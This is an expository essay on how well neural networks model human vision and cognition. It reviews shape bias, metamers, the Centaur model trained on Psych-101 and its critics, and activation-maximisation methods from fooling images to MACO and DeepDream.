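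These examples involve only single networks and particular pictures, but the general finding is well supported. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* summarises a series of studies in which people favoured shape and networks relied more on texture, and notes that training networks differently can reduce their preference for texture.

Training a network to rely on shape in one set of pictures evidently does not guarantee that it will do so in another. In 2022, Malhotra and colleagues tested people and networks on new objects that could be classified by either shape or another cue, such as the colour of one segment. People strongly preferred shape and could not learn to use some of the other cues at all. Networks relied more on the other cues, including networks that had first learned to rely on shape. This happened even when the experimenters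 froze 49 of a network's 50 layers so that new training could change only the last.

Other experiments concern how the parts of an object fit together. In 1996 John Hummel and Brian Stankiewicz taught people to recognise simple figures made of lines, and then showed them two kinds of altered figure. In one, a single line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In the other, two lines had moved, which changed more pixels but left all such relations intact. Across five experiments, people often mistook the figures with intact relations for the originals, but rarely did so when a relation had changed. Networks that Malhotra and colleagues tested in 2021 mistook both kinds for the originals, even after explicit training on such relations.

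In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Jenelle Feather and colleagues compared networks with people by starting from differences between images that have little effect on a network. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does, although its pixels may be very different. Metamers are easy to find for a single unit. If a unit gives three pixels the weights 2, 0 and −2, the middle pixel has no effect on it, so patterns that differ only there are metamers for that unit. To find a metamer for a whole layer, a program can start from noise and change the pixels step by step until the activations match.

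Every later layer receives only these activations, so the network must give a metamer nearly the same label as the natural image. People often cannot recognise the metamer, so they do not ignore the same differences as the network. A benchmark of natural photographs is unlikely to reveal this mismatch, because it contains no metamers.

### What defenders of the vision networks reply

The paper by Bowers and colleagues appeared with 29 commentaries. The researchers behind Brain-Score objected that the paper criticized the leading models without producing a better one. They also thought that building a separate model for each phenomenon would fragment the field. They said they were adding new comparisons with people to the leaderboard.

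Bowers and colleagues name alternatives, including JIM, a neural network that Hummel and Irving Biederman built in 1992 to implement a theory in which people recognise objects by their parts and the relations between them. JIM cannot take photographs as input, so it cannot get a score on the leaderboard. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a model of vision must do. It seems reasonable to want a model that works on real images, but that ability is no reason to prefer a model to JIM as an explanation of how people use the relations between parts. Adding more comparisons to the leaderboard would meet the main objection only if it reported results separately for each condition of each experiment.

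A second reply is that networks are changing quickly. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) argues that networks often come to succeed where they once failed, and the rise in error agreement with larger training sets supports this. It also argues that a successful model should account for both controlled experiments and observational data. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), however, argues that the mismatch between the strategies of networks and people gets worse as networks become larger and more accurate. Both papers could be right, since a network may make more human-like errors while still relying on different parts of the picture than people do. In that case, it would be unwise to expect ordinary engineering progress to produce a model of human vision.

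Another commentary gives its argument in its title: *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses*. On this view, the cat with elephant skin counts against particular networks, and researchers can respond by building others. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly see networks as a generic modelling framework for psychology that lets researchers study cognition as a whole without neglecting individual phenomena. This is a good reason to keep using networks, but it also means that one network's success only weakly supports the whole approach, and that researchers who report a high score need to state which hypothesis it supports.

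The participants agreed more than the titles of their papers suggest. In his reply to the commentaries, Bowers reports wide support for giving psychological research a central role in building better models of vision, and for trying new tasks, datasets and training objectives. In *The scientific value of explanation and prediction*, Lin (2023) expects the critique to encourage work that reconciles explanatory and predictive models.

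In a later defence, *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) try to explain why a trained network might share the brain's methods. They accept that many different networks can solve the same task, but argue that a few biological constraints greatly narrow the range, especially that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that activity and connections use energy.

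One of Whittington and Dorrell's examples is a version of exclusive-or with a third input that gives away the answer by some margin. When the margin is large, a network with one hidden layer uses this input, and two hidden units are enough to represent the four cases. When the margin is small, the network gives each case its own unit. They show that the difference in energy use between the two solutions can explain the switch, and anyone can tell which solution the network has learned by looking at its individual units. A brain that does the same task with the same energy demands might use the same solution.

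The argument is promising for areas such as the hippocampus, where networks trained to keep track of position develop units similar to the brain's. It doesn't yet answer the criticisms of vision networks. Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated" and say that researchers often don't know what the task is in vision, let alone the algorithm.

### How Centaur learned to predict people

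In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict behaviour across psychology as a whole. They built their model, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, on a dataset called Psych-101. They had compiled this dataset from 160 experiments on gambling, memory, category learning and other tasks, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript describes one participant's whole session in English, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which keys they pressed and any feedback.

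The further training left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small number of new ones. If a layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the modified layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where only L₁ and L₂ change during training and α sets the size of their contribution. L₁ has just eight columns and L₂ eight rows. For a table of 8,000 by 8,000, this means training 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Over the whole model, the additions came to 0.15 per cent of Llama's weights. The training program computed the error only at the participants' responses, so Centaur did not learn to predict the instructions. Training took about five days on a single processor.

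Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the person made. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69.

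| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out participants | The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | A gambling task with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the response the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the task-specific models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. The comparison may favour Centaur somewhat, because each task-specific model used a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could adapt to each participant using their earlier choices in the transcript.

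In the tests on new tasks, Centaur's large lead on Maggie's farm partly reflects how badly the task-specific model transferred. That model took its parameters from a gambling task with two options, and its score of 0.98 is only a little better than the 1.10 expected from guessing among three. Centaur's own training had included gambling tasks with two options and with more than three. In logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but was still far from predicting people's answers well. Its score of 1.65 means that it typically gave their actual answers a probability of 19 per cent. Centaur also predicted behaviour in six further kinds of experiment absent from its training.

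Binz and colleagues then let Centaur play on its own, feeding its choices back to it. This is a harder test because the model no longer receives a person's previous choices. In one gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. In another study, people had predicted the moves of either human players or an artificial agent in economic games. Centaur predicted the humans' moves correctly 64 per cent of the time and the agent's 35 per cent. The original participants showed a similar difference.

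Evidence from brain scans is weaker. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than Llama's did in 94 people playing a decision game. In five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was barely significant when pooled over layers and not significant in any single layer.

Binz and colleagues conclude from these results that researchers can discover models that capture human behaviour across many domains. They call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition, but leave turning it into a unified theory of cognition to future research. They also suggest inspecting Centaur's internal representations for hypotheses about people, and used its predictions to improve a much simpler model of how people choose between products.

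### A model of behaviour without cognition

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, deny that there is any path from Centaur to a theory of cognition. They say the 2024 preprint claimed even more, presenting Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. They mainly argue that theories of cognition consist of mechanisms and that Centaur proposes none. They call Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition".

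Orr and colleagues compare Centaur with Soar and ACT-R, two long-standing programs that try to explain many mental abilities with one set of mechanisms. Any serious theory of this kind rules out certain patterns, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve as time passes, or people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. They argue that Centaur could reproduce either pattern, because it could probably model any data with some statistical regularity.

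This argument is more convincing about the method than about the finished model. Once trained, Centaur has fixed weights and makes definite predictions that can be wrong, as many were for the artificial agent. But if the experimenters had trained it on people whose memories improved with time, it would presumably have learned that pattern instead. Critics made the same objection to the reading network.

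Orr and colleagues also point out that participants in the original experiments often saw pictures or had to respond under time pressure, while Centaur read a description. In the Go/No-Go task, for instance, 463 people had to press a key for some signals and withhold the response to others. Nobody gave the written version to human participants, so it is unclear whether people would behave the same way with it. Centaur also does not specify how long a mental process such as withholding a response should take. Binz and colleagues did predict response times from how uncertain Centaur was about each choice, and the resulting statistical model accounted for 87 per cent of the variance. But the prediction relied on a separate equation fitted to the human times, much like the conversion from error scores to milliseconds in the reading network of 1989.

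In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues value the Psych-101 collection but say that Centaur has not faced severe tests, meaning experiments that a false model would probably fail. They also report that it behaves in "wildly implausible" ways after simple changes to an experiment or when the instructions are absurd, which they attribute to its lacking the most basic limits on human cognition. A language model can consult every earlier word in its input, so nothing in its design makes it forget a list of digits as a person would.

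This criticism is compatible with Centaur's good scores, because nearly all its training data came from people doing feasible tasks under sensible instructions. A model can predict such data without representing the limits that would matter under other conditions. Bowers and colleagues add that even if Centaur behaved like a human in these tests, it would be unclear how much that advanced theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether replicating human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms of human cognition.

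Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, expected resistance. They recall an old worry that a unified model would provoke an "attack of the killer bees" from researchers defending established approaches, and they offer Centaur's record against rival models as an answer. That record is good evidence that Centaur predicts well, but it doesn't address the complaint about mechanisms, because the comparisons tested only prediction.

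### Does it read the task?

People tend to repeat themselves, so a model might also guess the next choice from the previous ones and ignore the task, which would undermine even the predictions. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025) each examined four experiments and reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the history of choices.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the question on a larger scale with their own models. They trained 14 language models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, and used eight of them for the main comparisons. They then removed information from the transcripts in stages and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

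R = (chance score − score with information removed) / (chance score − original score).

For example, with two options the chance score is 0.69. If a model's score worsens from 0.45 to 0.55, R is 0.14 divided by 0.24, or about 0.58. A negative R means the model does worse than guessing.

| What the models could read | Average R over 27 experiments |
| --- | --- |
| The full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
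| The layout and choices, with stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
| Little more than the choices | −0.26 |

So the instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, perhaps because the earlier trials usually make the task clear. But what participants saw and the feedback they got mattered a great deal, accounting for 75.7 per cent of the total loss. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models don't rely on the history of choices alone. Xie and Zhu's result held on the two sequential tasks that both studies included, but not on average.

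The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A model that had lost information could still get an R of 0 by guessing. These models scored below 0, so they must have kept making confident predictions with little information to support them. Some of the drop may have occurred because transcripts with phrases like "some points" in place of the actual points were unlike anything in the models' training. The test still counts against the simplest version of the shortcut explanation, under which removing the content should have barely lowered the scores.

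Another test makes strangeness a less likely explanation because it keeps all the content and only shuffles the earlier trials. In one experiment, 768 people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were independent, so their order should not matter, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, 1,295 people chose between smaller rewards sooner and larger rewards later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions here, as it should. The test covered only two experiments, though, and used models smaller than Centaur.

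### What more weights would buy

Oh and Gobet also found that Centaur's size contributes little to its accuracy on familiar experiments. Further training on Psych-101 improved the eight main models' scores by 0.188 on average, while going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights within one family improved the score by only 0.019. Matching their reproduction of Centaur took a model with 8 billion weights when the added table L₁ had 4 columns, but only 0.6 billion when it had 32.

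Model size mattered much more on new experiments. The eight models' scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 on held-out participants in Psych-101, but from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 experiments that were not in the training data. On these experiments, the largest model in each family was clearly the best, and the gains from size showed no sign of levelling off. Only three of the 14 trained models did better there than a plain 14-billion-weight language model that had not been trained on Psych-101. So for most of these models, learning to imitate participants in 160 experiments helped less in a new experiment than starting from a larger language model would have.

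Oh and Gobet do not regard their models as theories of cognition, because the models do not explain how a person arrives at a choice. They recommend using the models to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given that people are partly unpredictable. A theory that falls well short of the ceiling is missing some regularity in the behaviour, and a psychologist can look for it in the trials where the network predicts much better than the theory does. The estimate is trustworthy only for kinds of experiment that were in the training data. Even for those, Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the models' accuracy may have levelled off because of how they were trained, in which case people are more predictable than the estimate implies.

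## Finding the image that a unit responds to most

To find out how a network produces its answers, researchers often start by asking what its units respond to. Neuroscientists have long asked the same question about nerve cells. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, mention a classic example from 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that a neuron in a cat's visual cortex fired strongly for a bar of light, but only at certain positions and angles. Experimenters studying a living neuron usually have to try one picture after another. With an artificial unit, they can instead calculate how to change a picture to increase the unit's activation.

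This method is *activation maximisation*. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x),

the image for which the activation is largest. Nobody can try every image, so a program begins with a starting image, such as plain grey or random noise, and repeats the update

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x.

Here ∂a/∂x is the list of derivatives of the activation with respect to each pixel, and η is the step size. Backpropagation computes these derivatives, as it does in training, but the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

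*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method and used it on networks trained without labels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Training with labels made this easier, because the researchers knew in advance which output unit stood for which category.

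### One run with a small unit

The edge-detecting unit with weights 2, 0 and −2 and bias −0.5 is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the starting image has three pixels with values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which give an activation of 0.1. As long as the activation is above zero, its derivatives with respect to the pixels are the weights. With a step size of 0.05, each step therefore raises the first pixel by 0.1, lowers the third by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

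| Step | Pixels | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 1.5 |

At the fourth step, the first pixel reaches white and the third is already black. No image with brightnesses between 0 and 1 gives this unit a higher activation.

The middle pixel is still 0.5 because it started at 0.5 and has no effect on the unit. This dependence on the starting image becomes much more important in Google's dreaming images. A run that started from an even grey would never change the image, because the unit would be inactive and all the derivatives would be 0.

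In a deep network the derivatives change as the image changes, so the program has to recompute them at every step. It finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change would improve, so a very different image may activate the unit more. The researcher chooses the step size and when to stop. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 steps for each image.

### Neurons, channels and classes

The resulting image depends on what the researcher maximises. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) distinguish several targets, including a single neuron at one position in the image, a whole channel, and the score for a class.

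A single neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a patch of the image, so maximising its activation changes only that patch. Maximising the total activation of a channel produces the pattern wherever it fits. For example, when the edge filter slides along a row of eight pixels, the neuron at the first position responds most if the first pixel is white and the third is black, whatever the other six are. The channel's total activation is highest, at 6, when the row is white, white, black, black, white, white, black, black. The image then shows stripes, although the filter detects only one edge at a time. A repeated pattern in such a picture may therefore come from maximising a channel instead of a single neuron.

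Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* target channels. Zhu and Cangelosi extended this approach to a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. They treated the numbers at the same position in every patch's list as one channel.

To find an image for a class, the researcher can maximise either the class's score or its probability. A classifier computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Suppose there are three classes, each with a score of 2, so each has a probability of 33 per cent. If the scores of the other two fall to −1, the probability of the first rises to 91 per cent, although its own score is still 2. Simonyan and colleagues therefore maximised the score.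 They also tried maximising the probability and got less distinct pictures. Olah and colleagues got the same result, but they suggest that the reason may be that the softmax function is harder to optimise through.

### Why the plain method usually gives noise

Without constraints on the image, the method usually produces high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. These patterns activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person.

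One reason is that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a unit's response. AlexNet, a widely studied image classifier, takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers. Suppose a unit's weight for each number were either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every number by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, would raise the unit's total by 154,587 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, even though each number changed by only a hundredth of its range. If the signs of the weights varied irregularly, the change would look like faint static.

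Another reason, according to Olah and colleagues, seems to be that many networks move their filters in steps of more than one pixel. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall under two positions of the filter and their neighbours under only one, so the derivatives are larger at every other pixel. Repeated updates can build this up into a checkerboard. Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the patterns form.

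Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that such images can be unrecognisable. They mostly used an evolutionary program, which made random changes to images and, for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, kept the image that a version of AlexNet classified most confidently as that class. When the program changed pixels independently, the images looked like television static. The network's median confidence in them was 21.59 per cent after 20,000 generations, but for 45 classes the program found static that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence. When the program built images from regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. They also started from the average training image with a little noise added and followed the derivatives, which produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified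 with 99.99 per cent confidence.

Confidence here is a softmax probability, so it may be high partly because the other classes scored low. But the images did share features with the objects they were labelled as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" combined the orange of the animal with the blue of water. AlexNet also gave the same wrong label to 20.7 per cent of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, a network with a different design.

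Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation is that a classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is. It has to divide the whole space of possible images, including the enormous part that contains no photographs, so the region it assigns to "starfish" may be much larger than the region that pictures of starfish occupy. An image can therefore lie deep inside the assigned region and still be far from any picture of a starfish.

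They also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. For a network that reads handwritten digits, 15 rounds of this made no difference, because evolution kept finding new images that the network classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. For the ImageNet network, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network had partly learned to detect the program's style. People had used the same kind of program to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and the network put 45 of 70 of these pictures into the class for generated images.

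A fooling image is a valid result of activation maximisation, because the unit really does respond strongly to it. But finding out what the unit does with photographs requires restricting the search to images that are more like photographs.

### Priors and what they assume

A *prior* is a constraint that the researcher adds to keep the image similar to natural ones. Simonyan and colleagues used a simple prior, maximising

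S(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S is the class score, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the image's pixels and those of the average training image, and λ sets how much these differences count. For the edge unit, with an average image of even grey and λ = 4, the best image changes from white, grey and black to the brightnesses 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the activation falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The middle pixel now gets its value from the prior. Even if it had started at 0.9, the penalty would have pulled it back to 0.5.

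This prior assumes only that pixels stay fairly close to their average values, which can also be true of static. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure, the penalty made the images more recognisable and the network slightly less confident. Later researchers added stronger priors.

#### Smoothness penalties

A smoothness penalty is based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. One version adds up the squared differences between neighbours. The row 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 scores 3.2, while a single sharp edge, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, scores only 0.64. But a gradual fade from 0.9 to 0.1 over the six pixels scores about 0.13, so the penalty is lower for blurred edges than for sharp ones. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues note that both methods suppress real edges along with the noise, and that an edge-preserving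 filter helps somewhat.

#### Small random shifts

Another remedy is to randomly shift the image by a few pixels before each update. This assumes that the unit will still respond to what it detects after a small shift. Moving the alternating row above by one pixel swaps its light and dark pixels, so a pattern that works at one alignment may fail at the next, and updates that favour it tend to cancel out. The same shift hardly changes a band 50 pixels wide. Olah and colleagues shifted each image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The assumption is reasonable for most objects, but less so for a fine texture that a unit detects only at an exact scale or angle.

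#### Optimising in frequency space

Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave an image contains. Olah and colleagues changed these amounts rather than the pixels, and scaled them to reflect that natural images contain much more of the broad waves. They also accounted for how colours vary together in the training photographs.

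Suppose the program adjusts a number z, and the amount of a wave in the image is w × z. With plain gradient ascent, w multiplies the change twice, once in the derivative with respect to z and again when the change in z is converted into a change in the image. If w is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine wave, the broad wave grows 100 times as fast when the derivatives with respect to the amount of each wave are equal. Fine waves can still appear if the derivatives favour them for long enough. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also changes which image it reaches.

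Zhu and Cangelosi used this approach on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the class "ladybug", the images for all four models contained red and black spots. Those for MobileNet, the smallest network, tended to show clusters of repeated insects, while those for the transformer were more diffuse, without clear boundaries.

#### A trained image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a much stronger prior, a second network that had learned to draw realistic images. This generator, G, takes a list of numbers y, called a code, and turns it into a picture. They searched for the code that maximises

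a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

with λ = 0.005, keeping both networks fixed. They also kept each number in the code within a range based on the values that real photographs produce.

The generator's pictures looked far more like photographs than earlier ones had, but the method depends on the generator being able to draw whatever the unit responds to. It drew faces badly, for example. The pictures also tended to get worse when the network under study had a different design from the one used to train the generator.

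Such pictures may show more about the generator than about the unit. To test this, the 2016 study trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. One network's altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, another's had their colour channels swapped, and the third's were blurred. The generator had not been trained on any altered photographs, yet its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal.

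This is good evidence that the target unit can override the generator when the difference is large, but weaker evidence that it can do so for small details. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, the unit has probably learned to use grass. But the generator also learned from ImageNet photographs, so it may draw grass around a mower whether or not the unit responds to it. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit.

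#### Fixing the strength of each wave

Methods without a trained generator had trouble with newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the images Olah and colleagues' method produced for a vision transformer contained much more high-frequency energy than natural images do. Their method, MACO, prevents this.

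Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and changes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)).

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases that the program adjusts, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues adjusted only the phases because people recognise objects mainly from phase. They still needed two other techniques, random cropping and added noise, compared with about ten for the older method.

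Fel and colleagues then gave the pictures to six other classifiers. Across three source networks, the classifiers recognised the intended class in 48 to 97 per cent of MACO's pictures and 20 to 64 per cent of the older method's, and MACO did better in all 18 comparisons. MACO's pictures therefore depend less on the quirks of one network. Separately, the researchers tested with human observers whether the pictures help people understand a network.

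MACO relies on the assumption that an image with average magnitudes can be informative. But to activate a unit that responds to a fine, regular grid, an image might need far more of one wave than a typical photograph contains. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing some of a network's features, including spurious ones, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

Their tests also show a trade-off between realism and class score. When they removed the cropping and noise, the pictures' class score rose from 5.05 to 11.7. But the pictures also became less natural, as their FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, rose from 208 to 325.

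### The trade-off as a formula

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, express this trade-off mathematically. Instead of seeking one best image, they look for a probability distribution over images. Let p(x) be the probability of image x among natural images, and q(x) its probability in the set that someone will use to explain the unit. They measure the distance of q from p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

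KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)),

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as q gives more weight to images that are rare in nature. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a required level, the one with the smallest divergence is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βa(x)) / Z.

Z is the sum of p(x) exp(βa(x)) over all images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential comes from the logarithm in the divergence. When the divergence is at its minimum, shifting a little probability between images without changing the average activation cannot bring q closer to p. This is true only if log(q(x)/p(x)) equals βa(x) plus a constant.

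The required average determines β, which sets how strongly activation affects an image's probability. At β = 0 the exponential is 1 for every image, so q is the distribution of natural images and does not depend on the unit. As β grows, images that activate the unit strongly become more probable, and at very large β nearly all the probability goes to the image with the highest activation, however rare that image is.

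Suppose there are only three images and the unit responds to dogs. A street scene has a natural probability of 0.9 and produces an activation of 0, a photograph of a dog has a probability of 0.099 and produces an activation of 2, and a patch of static has a probability of 0.001 and produces an activation of 4.

| β | Street | Dog | Static | Average activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
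| 1 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 2.45 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 3.99 |

For β = 1, the three products p(x) exp(βa(x)) are 0.9, 0.732 and 0.055. Their sum, Z, is 1.686, so the dog's probability is 0.732/1.686, or 43.4 per cent. The dog's probability rises first because the dog is fairly common and activates the unit moderately well. Demanding much higher activation turns the explanation into static, as happens with the plain method.

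The distribution closest to that of natural images is not always the clearest for a person. Discarding every image with an activation below 1 gives the dog 99 per cent and static 1 per cent, with an average activation of 2.02. The formula reaches the same average with β at about 1.71, which gives the street 18 per cent, the dog 62 per cent and static 19 per cent. This second distribution diverges less from p, 1.87 against 2.30, but most people would learn more from the set that is almost all dogs. Zhou and colleagues themselves distinguish realism from interpretability.

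### Making images or searching for them

Instead of synthesising an image, researchers can run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. These images are always natural, and they can show more variety than a single optimised picture. But they don't show which part of the photograph matters, as with the mower on its grass, and the most informative image may not be in the collection. Olah and colleagues argue that synthesis can separate what causes an activation from what only occurs alongside the cause.

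Zhou and colleagues find statistical biases in both approaches. Searching with a cut-off has a boundary bias, because high activations are rare and most of the photographs that pass are likely to be only just above it. The selection can also change with small shifts in the cut-off. If three photographs have activations of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, moving the cut-off from 10 to 10.25 removes two of them, and the unit may then appear to detect something else. In a simulation with a required average of 7, raising that average slightly changed the cut-off distribution nearly twice as much as the one given by their formula.

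Weighting the photographs by exp(βa(x)) instead of using a cut-off does not fully solve the problem, because in a finite collection a few extreme examples can still get nearly all the weight and so represent everything the unit responds to. With activations of 10, 9 and 8 and β = 5, for example, the first photograph gets 99.3 per cent of the weight.

Optimisation has a bias that Zhou and colleagues call typical-set mismatch. The most probable outcome can be quite unlike the usual ones. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but an actual sequence nearly always has around 60 heads. Similarly, the image with the highest combination of activation and prior may be very different from the images that ordinarily excite the unit.

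Optimised images can also contain artefacts of the prior. Maximising a(x) − λR(x), where R is a penalty, gives the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as the prior, a rough substitute for p(x). If R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, smooth images have the highest prior probability, so the result may look smooth whatever the unit detects.

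To avoid these biases, Zhou and colleagues generate images from their formula with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. At each step they adjust the picture to increase the activation. They compared the method with MACO on 100 features of a recent vision network, at roughly equal activations. Their pictures scored 0.58 to MACO's 0.42 on one automatic measure of image quality, and 6.78 to 4.49 on another. A model trained to make realistic pictures should do well on such measures, so these scores are weak evidence that the pictures describe the features more accurately. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may miss unnatural patterns that influence the network.

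Synthesis and search can also correct each other. Olah and colleagues describe a channel whose optimised picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then made several pictures at once, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel mostly detected the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

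## Google's dreaming images and their dependence on the starting picture

DeepDream, a program that Google released in 2015, starts from a picture that the user supplies and exaggerates whatever a chosen layer of a network detects in it. The results are striking, but it is hard to tell how much of them comes from the network and how much from the picture. When researchers synthesise an image to find out what a unit responds to, they usually want the starting image to have little effect on the result.

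### What Google published in 2015

Alexander Mordvintsev, a software engineer at Google, made the first of these images in May 2015. He told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that he woke from a nightmare and at two in the morning tried an experiment he had been considering for some time. He wanted a network to increase a photograph's resolution by adding detail. The network added details, "but not the ones I expected".

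Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described the method on 18 June in *Inceptionism*, named after Inception, the design of the network they used. They wrote that researchers understood surprisingly little about why some networks work and others don't. They wanted to see what happens at each layer and check whether a network had learned the right things. They also wondered whether artists might use the method. *DeepDream* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a second post, published on 1 July, released the code after programmers and artists had asked how the pictures were made. Users could supply their own image, choose the layers, set the number of repetitions and the amount of zoom, or substitute another network.

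The June post describes two procedures that are easy to confuse because both change an image while the network's weights stay fixed. One starts from noise and produces an image of a class the researcher names, such as "banana". The other, the only one usually called DeepDream, starts from a picture and has no named target. The complaint that the result depends on the input applies much more strongly to DeepDream.

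### Drawing a named class from noise

To draw a banana, the program starts with random noise and changes it step by step towards what the network classifies as a banana, much as Simonyan and colleagues had done in 2013. Mordvintsev and colleagues say this works well only with a prior, such as a requirement that neighbouring pixels be correlated. They were surprised that networks trained only to tell images apart contain so much of the information needed to draw them.

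Google's researchers proposed such pictures as a check on what a network has learned. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its size, colour and orientation should not matter. If the picture for "fork" lacked tines, or always included a plate, training would have gone wrong.

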